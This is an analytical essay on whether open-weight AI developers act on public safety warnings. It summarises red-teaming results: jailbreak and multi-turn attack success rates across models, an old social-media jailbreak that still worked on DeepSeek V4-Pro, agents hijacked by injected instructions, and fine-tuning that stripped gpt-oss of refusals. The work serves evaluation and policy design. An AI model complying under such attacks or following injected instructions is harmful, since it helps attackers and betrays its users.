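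The research organisation GovAI argues in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that existing reporting laws don't reliably carry warnings to outsiders. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers.

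MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST wants to set up a community where organisations share lessons from incidents, and to write voluntary principles for cases where a highly capable agent goes beyond its task during training or testing. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in the workshop behind these plans. If NIST makes the community equally broad, a small American lab could hear about an incident without joining either the Forum or the Alliance, but a lab in Paris or Beijing would probably have to wait for NIST to publish the lessons.

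## Whether outsiders act on the warnings they receive

The worry that warnings don't reach outsiders also assumes that a lab in Paris or Beijing would act on a warning if NIST's community or the Alliance's exchange delivered one. Many warnings about open-weight models are already public, so one way to test this assumption is to look at what the developers released next.

### Three reasons a lab might do nothing

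A lab that leaves a known flaw in its model may simply not have heard of it. It may have heard but lack the staff, computing power or expertise to fix it. Or it may be able to fix it and decide that the work isn't worth the cost, the delay or the loss of helpfulness. From outside these look the same, because the next model has the same flaw. But they predict different responses to help:

| Why the lab did nothing | What the public record would show | What would test it |
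|---|---|---|
| It didn't know | It fixes flaws soon after hearing of them | Send a private notice before the next release |
| It lacked the means | It makes cheap fixes and skips expensive ones | Offer a ready-made test, expert help or computing power |
| It lacked a reason | It leaves even cheap, well-known fixes undone | See whether it acts when a big customer or a regulator insists |

Adding a lab to a mailing list for safety warnings helps only if the lab didn't already know about the risks. Nobody seems to have run these experiments on AI developers, so the evidence has to come from the public record.

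### Fifteen months of warnings about DeepSeek

DeepSeek has probably received more public warnings about jailbreaks than any other open-weight developer. In February 2025, a few weeks after it released R1, researchers reported that every jailbreak they tried on its model had worked (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*).

CAISI published a larger evaluation that September, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions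 meant to divert them from the user's task. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so releasing weights probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

In May 2026, three researchers at FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the successor to V3.2 (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak already posted on social media for V3.2 worked on V4-Pro every time without any changes, and two other simple attacks worked more than 99% of the time.

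It's hard to say whether DeepSeek improved in between. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4, which NIST also published, cover five areas of capability but not safeguards, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 94%.

DeepSeek almost certainly knew about the general problem. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, when they point out that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model can still be jailbroken. Lack of resources is a poor explanation for missing the old jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues put the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes, and a company that can train V4-Pro has the resources to try an old prompt on it. Their tests also ran through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have filtered out the known wording.

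So either DeepSeek's staff hadn't seen that post or they didn't think it was worth acting on. A private message containing the jailbreak, sent a month before the release, would have helped show which was true. There is no public sign that anyone sent one.

The way the American government delivered its warning can't have helped. In NIST's announcement of the September results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the evaluation a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An engineer at DeepSeek could reasonably have read this as trade policy. The 94% figure was still worth checking, and DeepSeek could have checked it without trusting Lutnick.

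### Members' open models fail too

If outsiders fail these tests because they miss warnings, the Forum's members should do much better. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Cisco security researchers Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used the company's own testing product on eight open-weight models, four from Forum members and four from outsiders. Each model got 1,024 single harmful prompts, as well as longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's answers, for example by starting with innocent questions. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

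| Model | Developer in the Forum? | Success with a single prompt | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | No | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 32B | No | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | Yes | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | No | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 6.4% | 39.7% |
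| Google's Gemma 3 1B | Yes | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Over a conversation, the attacks succeeded an average of 52% of the time against members' models and 77% against outsiders'. That difference doesn't prove much, because each group had only four models and the results varied widely. Z.ai's model resisted the attacks better than Meta's and Microsoft's. Google's figure comes from a very small model and may not reflect how its larger ones would perform.

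Meta's result is the most useful for telling the explanations apart, because Meta belonged to the Forum and had plenty of money and staff. Chang and colleagues attribute its high score to a decision to release a capable model and leave safety to the people who build on it, and they quote Meta telling developers that they are "in the driver seat". Another warning about jailbreaks probably wouldn't have changed that decision. Mistral may have made a similar decision, since it said openly that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms.

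### Why a poor score doesn't prove indifference

Some developers try hard and still fail. Two of the same Cisco researchers later ran similar tests on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, the success rate for attacks over a conversation ranges from 8% to 88%. Gemini 3 Pro gave way in 73% of them, GPT-5.4 in 25% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 11%. Google sells Gemini to businesses and hears whatever the Forum's members share, so it had the information, the means and a commercial reason to do better. Resisting a patient attacker is evidently difficult. (These tests left out the extra filters that companies put around their products, so customers may be better protected than the figures suggest.)

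A model that refuses dangerous requests more often usually refuses harmless ones more often too, and customers notice the unnecessary refusals sooner. Because downloaders can remove refusals, an open-weight developer may also decide that refusals aren't worth much effort and concentrate on filtering the training data instead.

The comparisons aren't always equal either. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. This fairly reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but it is a less fair measure of how much care each developer took in training, because any filters on Z.ai's own service didn't count.

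Test results can also conflict. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. In July 2026, the security company F5 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 on its index of resistance to common attacks, far below Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (81.13) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 (73.80). Both results could be right if CAISI's comparison didn't include those two models. Still, a manager at Z.ai who wanted to ignore one result could cite the other.

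### What the tests of GLM-5.2 found

CAISI's July 2026 assessment is more useful to a developer than a single failure rate because it separates what GLM-5.2 did well from what it did badly. The testers wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests and tried each model with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. No publicly known attack hijacked an agent running on it.

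One would expect these results if Z.ai had tested its model against published attacks, but they don't prove that it did. CAISI notes that Z.ai had reported no safeguard results of its own.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused when given ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, though CAISI didn't say that the purpose was malicious. The model answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai therefore had a precise, public description of what to work on before its next release, GLM-5.3, but little time to do it. CAISI dated the assessment 8 July (it quotes a stock market value from 17 July, so it may have come out later), and Z.ai's statement on the release of GLM-5.3 is dated 14 August.

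### A warning four days before a release

Moonshot had even less time with Kimi K3. It launched the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their warning that K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result overstates what K3 could do to a well-run company.

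*Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights anyway. Four days is probably too short to retrain a model's refusals and check the result, which could explain why Moonshot didn't fix the problem, but not why it didn't delay the release. A delay would have required no expertise, but it would have disappointed users and given competitors time to catch up. Moonshot may also have judged the danger acceptable, because K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack in 41 tries.

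It isn't known whether the institutes told Moonshot about their findings before publishing them. If they did, the company had more than four days to act. Otherwise, we can learn very little from this case about how an outsider would treat a warning that arrived in time.

### Developers that changed how they release models

OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, is the best-documented case of a developer testing worst-case risks before releasing a model's weights. OpenAI is a Forum member, but it published its method, which lets outsiders copy it, and said it hoped others would find it useful. Developers had usually estimated a model's danger by counting how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will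 alter.

The OpenAI researchers therefore altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking challenges. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

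The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. In biology it was generally the strongest open-weight model, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI hadn't altered the rival models in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model stayed below the "High" level of risk in both areas. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

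OpenAI did here what it recommended to others, and it made the final judgement itself, although the nonprofit SecureBio ran some of the biology tests. Few outsiders could repeat the whole exercise, which assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and relied on OpenAI's own training system and on biology data that took expertise to put together. Z.ai or DeepSeek could probably do something close to it, but a ten-person startup couldn't.

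Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest sign of an outsider changing its practice. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai cited the risk of misuse and opened access in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through the online service, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was much more cautious than publishing the weights on launch day, and it resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April, except that Anthropic never released the weights.

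This account comes from Z.ai's own statement in a document that three of its employees helped to write. It leaves out how long each stage lasted, what the partners found and whether Z.ai changed anything in response. Anthropic's complaint in September that GLM-5.3 had no meaningful protection against misuse suggests that the gap CAISI had described in July remained. Z.ai seems to have changed its release process more than the model itself.

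The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 goes further, at least in writing. It treats worst-case tests like OpenAI's as a necessary step before releasing weights. It also advises developers to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, give auditors full access and suspend a release if a model crosses a red line. Its reference list includes OpenAI's worst-case study, the Cisco study of eight open models, and Qi and colleagues' study of innocent fine-tuning. People at Z.ai had clearly read these warnings without needing membership in the Forum, which is good evidence that publishing a warning is often enough to reach outside developers.

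But the framework is advice and doesn't bind Z.ai. It came out three months after GLM-5.3 and contains no results from a worst-case test of that model. The next large GLM release will be better evidence of whether Z.ai follows its own advice. Z.ai will have done so if it publishes worst-case test results before the release.

Thinking Machines Lab, a founding partner of the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a proposal called *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026. Tse and colleagues cite it in support of staged release. They don't report whether the lab has released a model in stages, so for now the proposal counts as a stated intention.

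### How many releases come with safety results

Nobody seems to have counted how many open-weight releases in 2025 or 2026 included published safety tests. The closest substitute is a remark by Chang and colleagues about the documentation for the eight models in their study. They note that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely. Z.ai reported results on safety benchmarks for GLM-4.5 and admitted "room for improvement". Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security in their technical reports.

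Five of the eight developers said something, including all four Forum members and one of the four outsiders. The sample is small and the researchers chose it for other reasons, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for the thousands of models on Hugging Face. A developer's disclosures can also change from one release to the next. Z.ai published safety results for GLM-4.5 in 2025 but, according to CAISI, none on safeguards for GLM-5.2 a year later.

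A proper count would separate tests of a model's refusals from tests of what the model can do once someone has removed them. It would also record whether the developer published its test results before or after releasing the weights, since nobody can use results published after the release to argue for delaying it.

### What a small fine-tuner could use

Lack of means is a much bigger obstacle for a hobbyist or a small startup than for DeepSeek. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long and relies partly on private test questions. A firm that has fine-tuned GLM to help accountants could read the assessment and still not know whether its own version is safe.

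This community's habits make long reports even less suitable. According to earlier research summarised in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), developers on Hugging Face crowd around a new model and soon move on to a newer one. When they do maintain a model, they mostly try to improve its performance, whereas people who maintain ordinary software spend more time fixing faults. A fine-tuner is therefore unlikely to return to an older model because of a notice about it.

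A short automatic test would be easier to use. The base model's developer could supply harmful requests that are safe to publish, with a program that counts how many the fine-tuned model answers. The test has to be long enough to catch the problem. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests, a test with 30 of them has about a 96% chance of producing at least one bad answer. If the model answers only 1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the test needs about 300 requests to bring it back to 95%. Even 300 short requests take very little computing time compared with fine-tuning.

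A filter is less work for the fine-tuner because it runs outside the model and works however the model has changed. Mistral's Shieldstral might be suitable. Tse and colleagues accept that anyone who runs the model can switch such a filter off, but they think it still prevents accidents and discourages unskilled attackers. The accountants' startup does not want to switch it off, but it would have to pay to run a second model and accept that some requests would be wrongly blocked.

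For a firm that uses the weights unmodified, the simplest remedy is to switch to a corrected model. Few people who have fine-tuned the old version will repeat that work for safety alone. But many will move to the next version within months because it performs better, and they will get the correction too if the developer has included it. The old jailbreak still worked on V4-Pro, so its users didn't get that correction.

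Downloads are also very concentrated. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. The site has almost two million models, so 1% is roughly 20,000. A hub could cover nearly all downloads by sending a test only to the makers of those models.

### Whether better warnings would change much

The cases of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta can lead a sceptic to doubt the value of giving outsiders private warnings. If labs do not use public warnings, and even a Forum member chooses to release an easily manipulated model, then private warnings might achieve little and increase the risk of leaks.

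That argument is strong for jailbreaks, which every serious developer already knows about, but weaker for findings that are new to the recipient, such as the Medicare intrusion in August 2026. Many outsiders could have searched their logs for similar behaviour, as Anthropic did after the attack on Hugging Face, with almost no harm to their products.

The public warnings were also poor ones. Most came out after the developer had released the model. Several gave a failure rate without a remedy, and the September 2025 evaluation came with an attack on the recipient's country. There seems to be no published case of someone sending an open-weight lab a specific finding, with a test and a suggested fix, a couple of months before a release. Without one, it's too early to say whether outsiders would act on good warnings or ignore them.

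A trial wouldn't be difficult. FAR.AI or one of the government institutes could tell ten labs about a known flaw, give them a test for it, and check whether each lab's next model still had the flaw. Labs that fixed it had probably lacked the information. The organizer could then offer the other labs free help, and if a lab turned down help with an easy repair, lack of information wasn't the obstacle.

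Even a warning that the developer ignores can help others. A startup choosing between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro can read the published tests and pick the model that better resists jailbreaks, or add a filter before offering either to customers. If enough companies did this, DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to test its next model against old jailbreaks.
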